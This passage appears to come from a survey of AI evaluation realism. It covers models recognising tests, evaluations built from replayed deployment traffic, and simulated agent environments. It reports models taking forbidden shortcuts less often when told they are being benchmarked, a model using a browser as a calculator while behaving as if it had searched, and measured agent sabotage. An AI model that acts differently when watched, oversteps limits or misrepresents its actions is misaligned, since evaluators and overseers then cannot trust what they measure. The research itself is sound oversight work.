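A small experiment on newer models found a larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result may be compatible with the smaller effect above, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

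Importance weighting can't repair an evaluation in which every prompt looks like a test, because the set contains no examples of how the model behaves on prompts that look real.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

Developers can instead build the evaluation from deployment data. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a random user message and had a new model write the next answer. A grader then counted misbehaviour in these answers, and the researchers used the rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

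Simulated conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2. It classified them as tests, mentioned being tested and reasoned about oversight at rates that were each within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The forecast rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of those later observed. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it helped mainly with behaviours whose rates changed.

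The study also separated the effect of input drift from that of an inaccurate simulation. To isolate input drift, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from the previous model's, in the same simulated environment. To isolate the effect of the environment, they compared the simulated answers to GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real ones. The worst errors came mostly from the environment. The forecast of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A two-sample test on the prompts can't detect a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, because the prompts are the same in both.

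Even a large input drift had a limited effect on the accuracy of these forecasts. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat conversations, which were about two years older, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That result applies to chat, and they caution that public data would need separate validation for agentic tasks.

Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, call other services and change things as they go. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' replies and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% with all the extra information, when guessing would give 50%. This amounts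 to improving the simulation until a classifier two-sample test stops rejecting, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

Other papers change different parts of the evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real coding sessions from UK AI Security Institute staff to find out whether a model recognises a test by its task or by its surroundings. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end, and DISH, which runs the model inside the real software it is deployed in. It also cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

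Replayed traffic contains dangerous situations only as often as they occur in real use. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance weighting with known weights. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky type, and one in 10,000 of those leads to a catastrophic failure. Replaying a million random conversations would produce 0.1 such failures on average. Replaying 30,000 risky conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and each failure would count for a thousandth as much in the estimated rate. But the developers would need to know in advance which type is risky, and a new model with new tools may fail in conversations that nobody has had yet.
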